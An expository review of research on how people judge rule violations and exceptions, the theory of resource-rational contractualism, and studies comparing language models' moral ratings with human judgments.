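Misconduct that is irrelevant to a rule also affects whether people think the rule was broken. In one story, a blind man takes his well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. He is described either as a caring owner or as one who carries the dog in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four such stories, in which the act went against only the letter of the rule, agreement that the person had broken the rule averaged 2.60 for decent people and 4.37 for blameworthy ones. The difference was smaller but remained (4.06 against 4.74) in a further study that asked about blame separately, so that participants could express disapproval without saying "violated". As in Knobe's story about the chairman, a moral evaluation seems to affect what looks like a question of fact.

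Time pressure strengthened these moral influences. Flanagan and colleagues asked 359 people to answer either within a few seconds or after a delay. Those who had to hurry departed from the letter of the rule more than those who had time to reflect. Struchiner and colleagues similarly found that blameworthiness affected spontaneous judgments of whether someone had broken a rule, but not judgments made under more analytic conditions.

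This seems to conflict with the proposal in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* that people follow rules by fast thinking and work out exceptions by slow thinking. That study also found that rating the consequences first made no detectable difference to people's verdicts in any of the 25 scenarios. The researchers suggest that people had already considered the consequences without being asked. The two sets of results may also be compatible, because deciding whether someone broke a rule is a different task from deciding whether they were allowed to break it.

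People take longer to judge whether a rule was violated when its letter and purpose conflict. In Engelmann and colleagues' study, participants typically took about 2.3 seconds when the two agreed, 2.7 when only the purpose was violated and 3.0 when only the letter was. The researchers fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. In the fitted model, evidence built up more slowly in the conflicting cases, and people started out slightly closer to "violated" than to "not violated".

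### Comparing the explanations

People may know a richer rule with hidden exceptions, such as "no cutting, except in emergencies". Or they may consider whether cutting would defeat the line's purpose, whether it would do more good than harm, or whether the others would consent. Many cases fit all four explanations. A customer who has dropped his spoon is an easy exception to state, has already waited, delays the others by seconds and would meet no objection. The traveller with three hours to spare has nothing in his favour on any account. Other results are harder for particular explanations:

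| Result | Explanation it challenges | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most people let the diabetic go first | Purpose: she wants the main service and hasn't waited | Lines may also exist to serve urgent needs |
| A guide dog seems less of a violation than a quiet dog | Purpose: neither bothers anyone | None from the stated purpose alone |
| Most people allowed the jump in 14 of 28 stories about the new pool rule | Hidden exceptions: nobody could have learned any for this rule | General exceptions, such as emergencies, carry over |
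| The effects of everyone leaving the line help to predict verdicts on one person | Consequences: only one person left | Others might copy what they see |
| People care whether a child has already waited | Consequences: the delay to others may be the same | Unrewarded waiting is also a cost |

The explanation that rules have hidden exceptions is hard to test because anyone can add an exception after seeing the verdict, as Prinz complained about the rule against harm. It becomes testable only if researchers list the exceptions beforehand and then try them on a new rule. The explanation based on a rule's purpose makes definite predictions, many of them correct, but it can't account for the diabetic or the guide dog unless someone's needs are also considered. Jin and colleagues therefore propose that people consider both a rule's function and the costs and benefits of breaking it.

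None of the results in the table counts against imagined consent, but that is partly because it could fit so many different results. Reasonable people would probably agree to let the diabetic through, to admit the guide dog and to replace the crushed cookies. They would agree because of the need, or because of what the boy is owed, and an onlooker could respond to those facts without imagining anyone's agreement. The game in White and colleagues' model makes imagined consent more specific, because it implies that the frequency of a need should matter as well as its severity. But White and colleagues tested frequency only as part of the whole formula.

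In field experiments that White and colleagues cite, people in real lines rebuff most attempts to cut without a justification, but they are more likely to agree if they are given a good reason or offered money, and larger sums work better. These experiments measure whether people agree when asked, not whether an onlooker would excuse someone who didn't ask. A more direct test would keep the need and the delay the same and vary only whether the people waiting would mind. The study of Hank's stubborn neighbour did something similar for property. Researchers would also have to study lines outside the United States, where nearly all of these participants lived, because people with different queuing customs may agree to different exceptions.

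## Choosing between rules, calculation and agreement when effort is costly

Someone deciding whether to let the diabetic order first could apply a rule about emergencies, compare her need with a short delay for everyone else, or imagine what the others in line would accept. People seem to use all three methods, so a complete model would have to predict which one a person will use in a given case. Resource-rational contractualism tries to do this by treating agreement as the ideal and the other methods as ways to approximate it with less effort.

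### The argument in four steps

Levine and colleagues set out the theory in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The main function of morality is to settle interdependent choices, in which how well one person does depends on what others decide.
2. Ideally rational people would settle these choices by bargaining, and would reach arrangements that leave everyone better off than having no agreement.
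3. Real bargaining takes time, information, thought and goodwill, so people can't do it every time.
4. People therefore use shortcuts that approximate the agreements they would have reached.

The name "triple theory" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that theories of what is right, whether based on rules, consequences or agreement, reach the same verdict far more often than philosophers assume. Levine and colleagues use the name for an account of how people think.

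Levine and colleagues support the first step by pointing to a consensus among psychologists, anthropologists, economists and biologists. But settling conflicts could be morality's main function without being its only one. The consensus also doesn't establish how individual minds work, since an evolved sense of fairness could settle conflicts too. Levine and colleagues answer that instincts change too slowly to explain how quickly people revise their moral standards, as they did during the Covid pandemic. This is a good reason to think that people reason about their standards, but that reasoning could be about consequences instead of agreements.

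The second step fits some ordinary judgments. Few people blame a rich baker for charging a hungry customer, although total welfare would be higher if he gave the bread away. The theory doesn't depend on the Nash solution in particular. It does assume that people can refuse a deal, which isn't true when someone makes threats, and that nobody can back out alone after agreeing, which isn't true when nothing enforces the promise.

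The third step is hard to dispute, although asking sometimes takes less effort than thinking, as when you ask a housemate whether she minds the window open instead of working out her answer. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step.

### Nine ways to settle a dispute

Levine and colleagues arrange the shortcuts in a grid. One dimension covers substitutes for an actual negotiation. People can imagine one (model-based) or reuse the result of an earlier one (model-free), labels chosen by analogy with the two kinds of learning. The other dimension covers substitutes for terms that apply to a single case. People can use a welfare standard, which sets how much each person's wellbeing counts, or an action standard, which sets what kinds of act are allowed.

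Suppose Dana plays the drums in the evening, and her neighbour Ivan has to get up at five.

| | Negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | They talk and agree when she will stop tonight | Virtual bargaining: she works out what he would accept | Precedent: he once agreed to stop drilling at 9, so she stops at 9 |
| Welfare standard | He gets angry, and she starts to take his sleep more seriously | Implied valuation: she considers how little she would seem to care about him | She weighs her practice against his sleep, as they usually do |
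| Action standard | The residents vote on quiet hours | Universalization: she asks what would happen if everyone felt free to play at night | She follows the building's rule of no music after 10 |

Neighbours rarely discuss the question in the middle row, whether one of them should value the other at a half or at three quarters. Levine and colleagues think that they negotiate it through emotions. Anger can be a demand for more consideration, and remorse can be a way of granting it. A child who complains that her sister got more juice may care less about the juice than about who matters more to their parents.

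Some invented numbers show how the methods can differ. Without an agreement, Dana plays until late while Ivan bangs on the wall.

| Drumming stops at | Value to Dana | Value to Ivan | Product of gains | Sum, equal weights | Sum, Ivan's value halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 pm | 9 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 9 pm | 8 | 6 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| 8 pm | 5 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 10 |

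If they bargain, the Nash solution is 9 o'clock. Virtual bargaining gives the same answer if Dana guesses Ivan's values correctly. Adding up their welfare with equal weights gives 8 o'clock, but if Dana gives Ivan's welfare half the weight of her own, the sum gives 9 o'clock again. Following the building's rule, which lets her play until 10, takes no thought but loses most of what they could gain from an agreement.

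The cells are also connected, since an agreement about one evening can set a precedent, which can then become a rule. A useful rule has to be general enough to apply often, but not so general that it usually gives the wrong answer. A rule against robbing a particular woman in a particular café on 7 May would never be wrong, but hardly anyone would need it.

The grid leaves out at least one common shortcut. In *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, Radkani and Saxe add that people can let legitimate representatives decide, as when residents leave noise complaints to a committee. Some of the shortcuts also seem to need simplifying themselves. *How do People Universalize?* points out that fully imagining a world in which nobody respects queues is extremely complex, because each person's plans depend on what they expect the others to do.

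Replacing a real conversation with an imagined one may even change the right answer. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, note that people who think a procedure was fair often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject. Ivan might happily agree to 9 o'clock if Dana asked him, but resent the same hour if she chose it for him. In that case, imagining the conversation would save effort but wouldn't achieve the same result, because part of what Ivan wanted was a say.

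### When a better method is worth the effort

The trade-off between accuracy and effort can be written as

$$\text{value of method } m = s\,a_m - c_m$$

where $s$ is how much is at stake, $a_m$ is the share of the possible benefit that the method is likely to secure, and $c_m$ is the effort it takes. This equation is only an illustration, since the theory itself is mostly verbal. Suppose following a rule secures 70% of the benefit at a cost of 1, imagining a negotiation secures 85% at a cost of 4, and actually negotiating secures 95% at a cost of 14. The rule is then the best choice when the stakes are below 20, imagining is best between 20 and 100, and negotiating is best above 100.

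Unfamiliar situations should have a similar effect to high stakes, because existing rules fit them less well. If the rule secured only 40% of the benefit, imagining a negotiation would become worthwhile at stakes of about 7. Levine and colleagues also predict that people will question a standard when they expect to gain from a new deal. For example, if two colleagues want the same vacant office, the one with more leverage will prefer bargaining to a rule based on seniority. Because this prediction is about self-interest, it could hold even if the rule were perfectly accurate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the theory for AI systems.

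People can't calculate how accurate a shortcut is without already knowing the ideal answer, so they would have to learn which methods to trust. One way is to store a value for each method and update it after each result, as a model-free learner does for acts. Suppose Dana's stored value is 8 for imagining Ivan's wishes and 6 for following the building's rule. She guesses that he won't mind, but he is furious, and she counts the result as −2. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of imagining falls to 8 + 0.3 × (−2 − 8) = 5, so next time she follows the rule. People with different experiences could therefore come to rely on different methods even if they were equally intelligent and cared equally about others.

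This kind of learning works only if people find out about their mistakes. Mullen and Bauman describe research showing that negotiators overestimate how fair their positions are and how much others will agree with them, and that they can misunderstand each other even after negotiating. Someone who only imagines a negotiation has nobody to correct these errors. Learning from results also requires a measure of success, and people will learn to approximate agreement if they count a result as good when everyone gains, or to approximate the best total welfare if they judge results by their total welfare.

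### Raising the stakes

Wu, Ren and colleagues tested the prediction about stakes in *Resource-rational moral judgment* on 200 people, 50 in each of four groups. In one story, a doctor has a line of ten patients, and the first is not the sickest. Symptoms range from mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and from moderate to severe in the high-stakes version, but the relative difference between the first patient and the sickest is the same. In the other story, a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to follow the usual rule and to break it.

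| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient first (rule) | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away (rule) | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four averages moved in the predicted direction, although the change for turning the stranger away was small and significant only in a one-sided test. The payments participants proposed also changed. At high stakes, a distinct group gave the neighbours half the money. At low stakes, the answers were more spread out, and more of them were small sums that would just cover the damage.

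These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that anyone switched methods. Someone who always imagines a bargain should also find a larger offer more acceptable, as in the original story about Hank, and someone who always weighs outcomes may think that waiting matters more when symptoms are severe. Threshold deontology, the view that one should follow a rule until the consequences become bad enough, predicts the same pattern without giving effort any role.

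A better test would vary the effort needed to decide. Another version of the triage experiment changed the number of patients as well as the severity of their symptoms. People were more willing to depart from the rule when the problem was simpler, as one would expect if they were avoiding a difficult comparison. However, treating someone at the back of a long line first also means passing over more people, which gives participants another reason to object. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the line the same and making the patients' records harder to read.

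Evidence from time pressure is mixed. If rules take the least effort, people in a hurry should use them more. Wu and colleagues cite some studies that found this, others that found no effect, and one that found the opposite. A separate limitation is that participants gained nothing by thinking harder about an imaginary doctor, even when the patients' symptoms were severe. They may have carried over habits from real decisions, but an experiment with real consequences would be more convincing.

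The other direct test, by Trujillo and colleagues, partially supports the theory, since only about a third of people switched from a rule to bargaining as the stakes rose. A supporter could say that the rest found bargaining so easy or so hard that raising the stakes didn't change their choice. That would explain the result only if researchers measured each person's effort separately, instead of inferring it from the choices they want to explain.

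Wu and colleagues also gave their stories to three language models from 2023. GPT-4's ratings changed as predicted in three of the four comparisons, but when asked whom the doctor should treat first, it always chose the first patient. Mixtral's ratings changed reliably in one comparison and GPT-3.5's in none.

### Whether agreement is the right ideal

The triage experiment raises a further problem. As the stakes rose, people moved towards treating a sicker patient first. But the first patient in line would gain nothing by giving up her place, so a bargain made on the spot would let her keep it. Levine and colleagues could answer that everyone, before knowing who would be ill, would have agreed to treat the sickest first. Someone who thinks the ideal is to maximize welfare can explain the result without appealing to an earlier agreement.

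Lieder, Cheung and Maier make the general version of this objection in *What is Morality for?*, a commentary on the theory published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in June 2026. They point out that other ideals can be combined with limited resources in the same way. One is global consequentialism, which judges acts, rules, motives and ways of deciding by their consequences. On that view, a rule against stealing is a way of doing good with little mental effort. The mind might also pursue several moral aims at once, with shortcuts for each.

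Levine and colleagues think ordinary rules fit agreement better. Suppose breaking a promise would raise the promiser's welfare by 10 and lower the other person's by 9. Breaking it would increase total welfare, but most people think the promise holds unless the other person agrees to release the promiser. Similarly, taking a rich man's spare coat and giving it to a poor man would often increase welfare, but it would violate the rich man's property rights. A consequentialist can reply that everyone is better off when people can rely on promises and keep what they own. Levine and colleagues also discuss a nursery teacher who puts his pupils first at work and his parents first on holiday. They explain this by what he has agreed to do in each role, but a consequentialist can again point out that children get better care when particular adults are responsible for them. Lloyd argues more generally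 that Levine and colleagues overstate how many judgments rival theories struggle to explain, and in these examples he seems right.

Some direct evidence also suggests that people don't regard bargained outcomes as moral. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked participants about two solutions that bargaining theory treats as rational. More than 80% considered the outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. The first outcome was Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, so people weren't simply objecting to waste.

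Two scenarios can't refute a theory this broad, and Levine and colleagues already accept that people condemn some exploitative deals. But Rompikuntla and Shivnekar identify a deeper problem, that the theory conflates two ideals. One is Thomas Hobbes's contractarian ideal, in which self-interested people make the best deal their power allows, and the other is Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection. Levine and colleagues deliberately use "contractualist" for both. The ideals give similar answers when the parties are equals but very different ones when one side is desperate, so the theory needs to specify which ideal the shortcuts approximate.

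### Duties that nobody bargained for

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only interdependent choices, so it doesn't explain why people condemn harmless wrongs, or why they admire courage and prudence in someone whose choices affect nobody else.

Duties to one's own children are a more serious gap, because these do involve interdependent choices. An infant depends heavily on its parents' decisions but has no bargaining power. Levine and colleagues attribute the duty to natural selection, which favours people who care for their offspring. That is plausible, but then one of the strongest duties people recognise doesn't come from agreement. Lloyd's examples of animals and future generations extend the problem to others who can't bargain.

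The theory can explain concern for people who have little or nothing to offer in three ways. A shopkeeper may treat a one-time visitor as politely as a regular because he applies his usual standard too widely. Someone may help a stranger to show potential partners that they are generous. Or people may imagine a bargain of the kind Rawls described, in which nobody knows their own position. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they could explain kindness to almost anyone, so testing them requires cases where their predictions differ. For example, people who help in order to look generous should help less when nobody is watching, whereas the shopkeeper's habitual politeness should persist.

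Moral obligations can also feel unlike agreements. Residents can vote to start quiet hours at 9 instead of 10, but few people think a group could make cruelty acceptable by voting for it. People don't experience the rule about quiet hours as fixed, even though it is also a stored rule. This weakens one possible defense of the theory, that people experience their stored rules as fixed because they forget where the rules came from.

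### Partners, contracts and habits

Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, accept much of the theory but think it starts too late, because people need to identify reliable partners before an agreement is worth making. If Dana keeps her word only half the time and otherwise plays late, an agreement to stop at 9 is worth 4 to Ivan, the average of 6 when she keeps it and 2 when she doesn't. A model could lower the value of each agreement to account for this risk, but it would still leave out how people choose their partners, a choice Ivan can make only by moving.

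The theory also doesn't specify how the mind represents a contract. "Stop at 9" doesn't settle what Dana may do on New Year's Eve, or when Ivan is away. One commentary suggests that people store agreements as something like short computer programs, whose clauses they can recombine for new situations. Ordinary programs are too rigid for this. Smart contracts, which are legal agreements written as code, have lost millions of dollars because of events their authors hadn't foreseen. The commentary therefore proposes programs that handle probabilities, with clauses such as "play if you are confident that he won't mind". Such a model could also measure how much effort an agreement takes to remember and apply. Unlike the present theory, it could then predict when people will replace a long list of special cases with one general rule.

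Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, doubts that the methods form such a neat hierarchy. He argues that computing capacity alone doesn't determine which method people choose, partly because model-free decisions continue to influence judgment. For example, people are reluctant to fire a fake gun at someone, although working out that the gun is harmless takes almost no effort. The theory also allows for stakes, novelty and self-interest, but it assumes that people put a stored rule aside when a better method is worth the effort. If stored values influence judgment even then, people are combining methods instead of choosing between them.

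### What would refute the theory

In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues reply to the commentaries and use them to revise the theory, under the headings of extensions, challenges and wider applications. Revision makes sense for such a broad framework, but it can also protect it from being shown wrong.

Some of the original predictions are already hard to test. The pandemic was unfamiliar and dangerous, which should have favoured careful, case-by-case judgment, but many people began with crude rules, such as isolating completely, and worked out exceptions later. Levine and colleagues describe these rules as a rough first attempt at renegotiation, so the theory could have accommodated either response. High stakes can also be a reason to keep to a rule, as in air traffic control, where everyone's safety depends on knowing what the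 others will do. The theory needs to identify such situations beforehand.

The trolley cases look more like a failed prediction. Five lives are at stake in an unfamiliar situation, so the theory predicts that people will put aside ready-made rules and consider what those involved would agree to. Neither the man on the footbridge nor the man on the side track would agree to die. If all six had bargained before knowing their positions, they would have chosen to save the five in both cases, because that gives each of them a five-in-six chance of surviving instead of one in six. Neither kind of agreement explains why people accept throwing the switch much more readily than pushing the man. A stored rule against pushing people would explain it, but then the theory has to explain why such high stakes don't override the rule. Perhaps people refuse to push because refusing makes them look trustworthy,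 but in that case they aren't choosing a method for its accuracy.

Several experiments could test the parts of the theory separately:

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People save effort | Make the better method harder to use, without changing the outcomes | They use it just as often |
| Agreement is the ideal | Give people more time and information about a case like Dana and Ivan's | They move towards 8 o'clock, which has the highest total, instead of 9 |
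| People understand rules as agreements | Describe a foreign village's rules and ask what the villagers need | They infer only what a rule for maximizing welfare would imply |

The third test builds on an example from Levine and colleagues. In an imaginary village, anyone may take as much water as they like from a nearby well, but only one bucket a week from a distant one. People who are pregnant or ill may take one bucket a day from the distant well. A visitor could infer that the distant well has less water, and that its water is better or safer. According to the theory, people infer this through inverse planning applied to agreements: they ask what needs would have led the villagers to agree on these rules. But a visitor who thought the rules maximized welfare would draw the same conclusions, so the test needs rules that give everyone some benefit but produce less total welfare than other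 rules would.

The second test has a similar weakness, because a welfare calculation also gives 9 o'clock if Ivan's welfare counts between a third and three quarters as much as Dana's. Researchers would therefore have to measure how participants weigh the two neighbours in other decisions before asking when the drumming should stop.

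## How closely language models reproduce human moral judgment

Most of the models described so far need someone to translate a story into options, outcomes and probabilities before they can judge it. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can take the story as written, so it can judge thousands of stories without anyone coding them by hand. Some researchers therefore treat language models as candidate models of human moral judgment, and a few have proposed using them in place of human participants.

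In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared people's ratings of 464 good and bad acts with those of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and found a correlation of 0.95. This result, described in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), encouraged the idea that language models can simulate human psychology.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can read a rule such as the doctrine of double effect off them, so even perfect predictions of people's moral judgments wouldn't explain how people make them. Researchers can still learn something by changing one feature of a story at a time and checking whether the change affects the model's verdicts the same way it affects people's.

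### When two procedures agree until the wording changes

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the acts Dillion used and changed a word or two in each to alter its meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave the same task to four language models.

| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
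|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Took a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Ran on the course in order to win | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | ... to kill rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

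Suppose one procedure judges an action by inferring the person's intention, while another copies the rating of the most similar sentences it has already processed. Both would rate cutting off an elder's beard to shame him as wrong, but only the first would rate simply shaving him as acceptable.

Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original acts, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Centaur, a model trained further on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments, did no better on the reworded acts than the model it was built from (0.61 against 0.64).

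The original acts could hardly have revealed the difference, because people's average rating of each one was either above 2.3 or below −1.9. Giving every "good" act one score and every "bad" act another would have produced a correlation of 0.99 with those averages.

The lower correlations somewhat overstate the problem, because a few of the reworded acts are bizarre (one man stops his wife "leaving earth") and people disagreed more about the new versions, which makes their average ratings harder to predict. Neither reason explains why a model would rate running a marathon as immoral. The models were also old or small even by 2025 standards, so the experiment is weaker evidence that all language models rate acts by their wording than that agreement on familiar examples proves little.

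### Rule exceptions and generated dilemmas

Jin and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022. They assembled 148 stories from the studies of cutting in line, Hank's neighbour and the summer-camp pool, and tested whether language models could predict when most people would let someone break the rule. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, nearly always predicted that people would not allow it. About 99% of its errors were predictions that people would reject a breach they in fact accepted.

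The researchers then led the model through the steps that people seem to take. Before giving a verdict, it had to answer questions about the rule's purpose, whether the act would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. This raised its F1 score, which penalizes a model for giving the same answer every time, from 54 to 64. Accuracy rose much less, from 64.4% to 66.1%, or two or three more stories out of 148. Always answering "no" would have been 60.8% accurate.

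Nearly all the improvement came from the stories about lines, where the F1 score rose from 42 to 62. In the stories about Hank, it stayed close to 70, which is also the score for always answering "no".

InstructGPT answered the question about purpose about as badly as random guessing would (an F1 score of 37, against 42 for guessing), so it can't have improved by getting the purpose right. The improvement is therefore weak support for the theory behind the questions. Perhaps the extra questions made the final answer depend on something besides the literal rule. When the researchers asked for a verdict and an explanation without these steps, 79% of the explanations quoted the rule and ignored the new facts. For example, one explanation was that a child could not jump into the pool because of the splashing, even though there was no art class that day for the splashes to ruin.

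In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4 to write stories because suitable ones were in short supply. They produced 400 stories from 50 scenarios, each with eight versions that varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the person caused it or failed to prevent it. They tested 80 of the stories, all with mild harms and benefits, on 100 people and two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

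| Difference in people's ratings | Permissible | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable harm | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Act minus omission | +0.08 | +0.03 |

The models' ratings also followed the first two patterns. Neither people nor models treated harmful acts as clearly worse than harmful omissions, and people's permissibility ratings differed slightly in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. The models often declined to judge intention or gave it the lowest possible rating, and their intention ratings correlated with each other at only 0.30.

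All these effects on people were small, perhaps partly because of the stories. In one, an architect, Noor, renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it and disappoints them. The story presents this as a means of improving the park, but by the counterfactual test for intention, the disappointment is a side effect, because Noor would renovate just as gladly if nobody minded. GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions of a story together, so Fränken and colleagues had to generate them separately.

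### Varying intention and responsibility in newer models

Newer models' average moral ratings can be close to people's. In one story from *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people rated someone's responsibility for a disease at 3.94 out of 5 on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, averaged 3.91, while other models averaged 3.66. But many procedures could produce a close average on one story, including usually answering "4".

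Knobe's side-effect asymmetry is a better test because a model must rate two cases differently to reproduce it. People rate a harmful side effect as much more intentional than a helpful one. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports human ratings of 7.62 for the harmful effect and 4.47 for the helpful one. Versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral that had only learned to predict text rated the two nearly alike. After fine-tuning, a further round of training, all three showed a much larger asymmetry.

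This makes it harder to use the models to explain the human pattern. If the asymmetry came simply from how people use the word "intentionally", training to predict text should have been enough to produce it. The untuned models may have learned the pattern but been bad at answering questionnaires, in which case fine-tuning only made it visible. Either way, people didn't acquire the asymmetry through chatbot training, so a similar result in models could have a different cause.

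Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ran a much larger test of responsibility and blame. They varied whether each person in a story acted deliberately, acted freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The models had to rate each man's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none.

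The researchers gave 32 models 7,639 such questions, some based on real disputes posted online. Grok-4.3 did best. It chose the same answer as the human judges 58% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options, and its rankings of the people within a story correlated with theirs at 0.63. But the human judges were just two psychology experts, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both agreed. That removes many of the hard cases, so 58% isn't very high. The study also doesn't show whether ordinary people would agree more with the experts or with the models.

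Yu and colleagues then looked for the five factors inside five small open models. They trained a simple classifier to detect each factor from a model's internal activity just before it answered. They then pushed that activity in the direction the classifier had found, to see whether more "duty", for example, would produce more blame. Pushing toward deliberate action or duty increased both the responsibility and the blame that all five models assigned, provided the push was applied 60% or 80% of the way through the network. Pushing in a random direction did not have the same effect.

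This comes closer to showing a model's reasons than comparing verdicts does, because it shows that the factor influences the answer. Even so, the classifier could detect deliberate action and duty with nearly 90% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, whose blame judgments matched the experts' only 33% of the time. That model apparently represents some of the relevant factors but combines them differently from people.

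The results are less direct evidence about intention and counterfactual responsibility than they seem. "Intention" in this study means acting deliberately, so both of the generals who ordered air raids would count as intending what they did. The test therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes killing as a means from killing as a side effect. The factor closest to counterfactual responsibility is whether the person could have prevented the harm, and intervening on it had the least consistent effects of the five factors.

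### Changes that shouldn't matter

A procedure for making moral judgments should ignore irrelevant features of a dilemma. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about how well models' judgments match people's were invalid because the layout of the options had confounded them.

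Language also affects models' verdicts. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested nine models on everyday disputes from an online forum. Switching only the story's language between English and Chinese reversed 12% to 28% of verdicts, depending on the model, and switching only the language in which the model reasoned reversed 12% to 32%. These reversals are harder to interpret than those caused by labels. Chinese and American readers might disagree about some of these disputes, so a model that answers differently in Chinese could be inconsistent or could be reflecting a real difference between the people who write in each language.

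Current models also differ from one another in how closely they match people on hard choices. In a study of trolley-like dilemmas by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, quoted in the economist Alvin Roth's blog post *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human respondents. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo leaned strongly towards saving the greater number and hardly changed when instructed to judge differently. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in transplant decisions. The models prioritised patients' characteristics differently from people and rarely expressed indecision where people did.

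### Evidence of moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed in *Nature* that researchers should stop treating good answers as proof of moral ability. UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains the proposal through an interview with one of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May. The group distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. (Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance was a different one.)

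Google researchers would not count success on well-known dilemmas as evidence of moral competence, because a language model has probably been trained on the dilemmas and commentary about them. They want new cases, including some where a superficial resemblance points to the wrong answer. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* gives one of their examples, in which a father donates sperm to his son. The case resembles incest because of the family relationship, but it lacks what people usually object to in incest.

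Each case should then come in many versions. Some changes should alter the verdict. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. Other changes should make no difference, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday or asking for a short written answer instead of offering multiple choices. Across all these versions, a competent model would change its verdict only in response to the relevant changes, and would do so consistently.

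The remaining problem is that moral standards vary between cultures and fields of work. The group doesn't think a cleverer test can solve this, and suggests an international effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

Some evidence already fits the proposal. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models did better than non-experts on standard moral stories, in which someone has already selected the relevant facts. When the researchers buried those facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. This also limits how far language models solve the problem of turning a situation into something a theory can use, since the writer of a standard story has already done much of that work.

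Others think the doubts are out of date. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and that readers can check this by giving them any problem they like. This tests performance, but it is hard to tell from an open conversation which details the answer depended on. Low test scores can also mislead. RIET Lab, a small research group, had twelve leading models apply moral principles to cases and traced much of their low scoring to the output format it required and the way it framed the task.

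The roadmap's standard of moral competence also differs from the standard a psychologist needs, which is accuracy in reproducing human judgment. Seemingly irrelevant details can affect people's judgments. For example, how a blind man treated his guide dog affected whether people thought he had broken a rule. An accurate model of human judgment should reproduce that mistake, which a morally competent system should presumably avoid. A language model could therefore improve by one standard while getting worse by the other.

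### Interested parties and imagined consent

Universalization and virtual bargaining seem to have had no comparable test on current models. The closest test for virtual bargaining is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which includes 150 examples that test whether models can reason within five ethical theories, one of them based on bargaining. Models did better with some theories than with others, and favoured Bentham's utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. However, applying a theory on request is a different ability from judging as people do when nobody mentions a theory.

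Researchers could adapt the human experiments to test models directly. For universalization, they could tell a model that nobody else will use the new fishing hook and vary only how many people would like to. They would need a new setting, because the original stories have been public since 2020. For consent, they could keep Hank's offer and the damage the same and change only whether his neighbour is reasonable or stubborn. If the model's verdicts didn't change, it would be missing something that influences at least some people's judgments.

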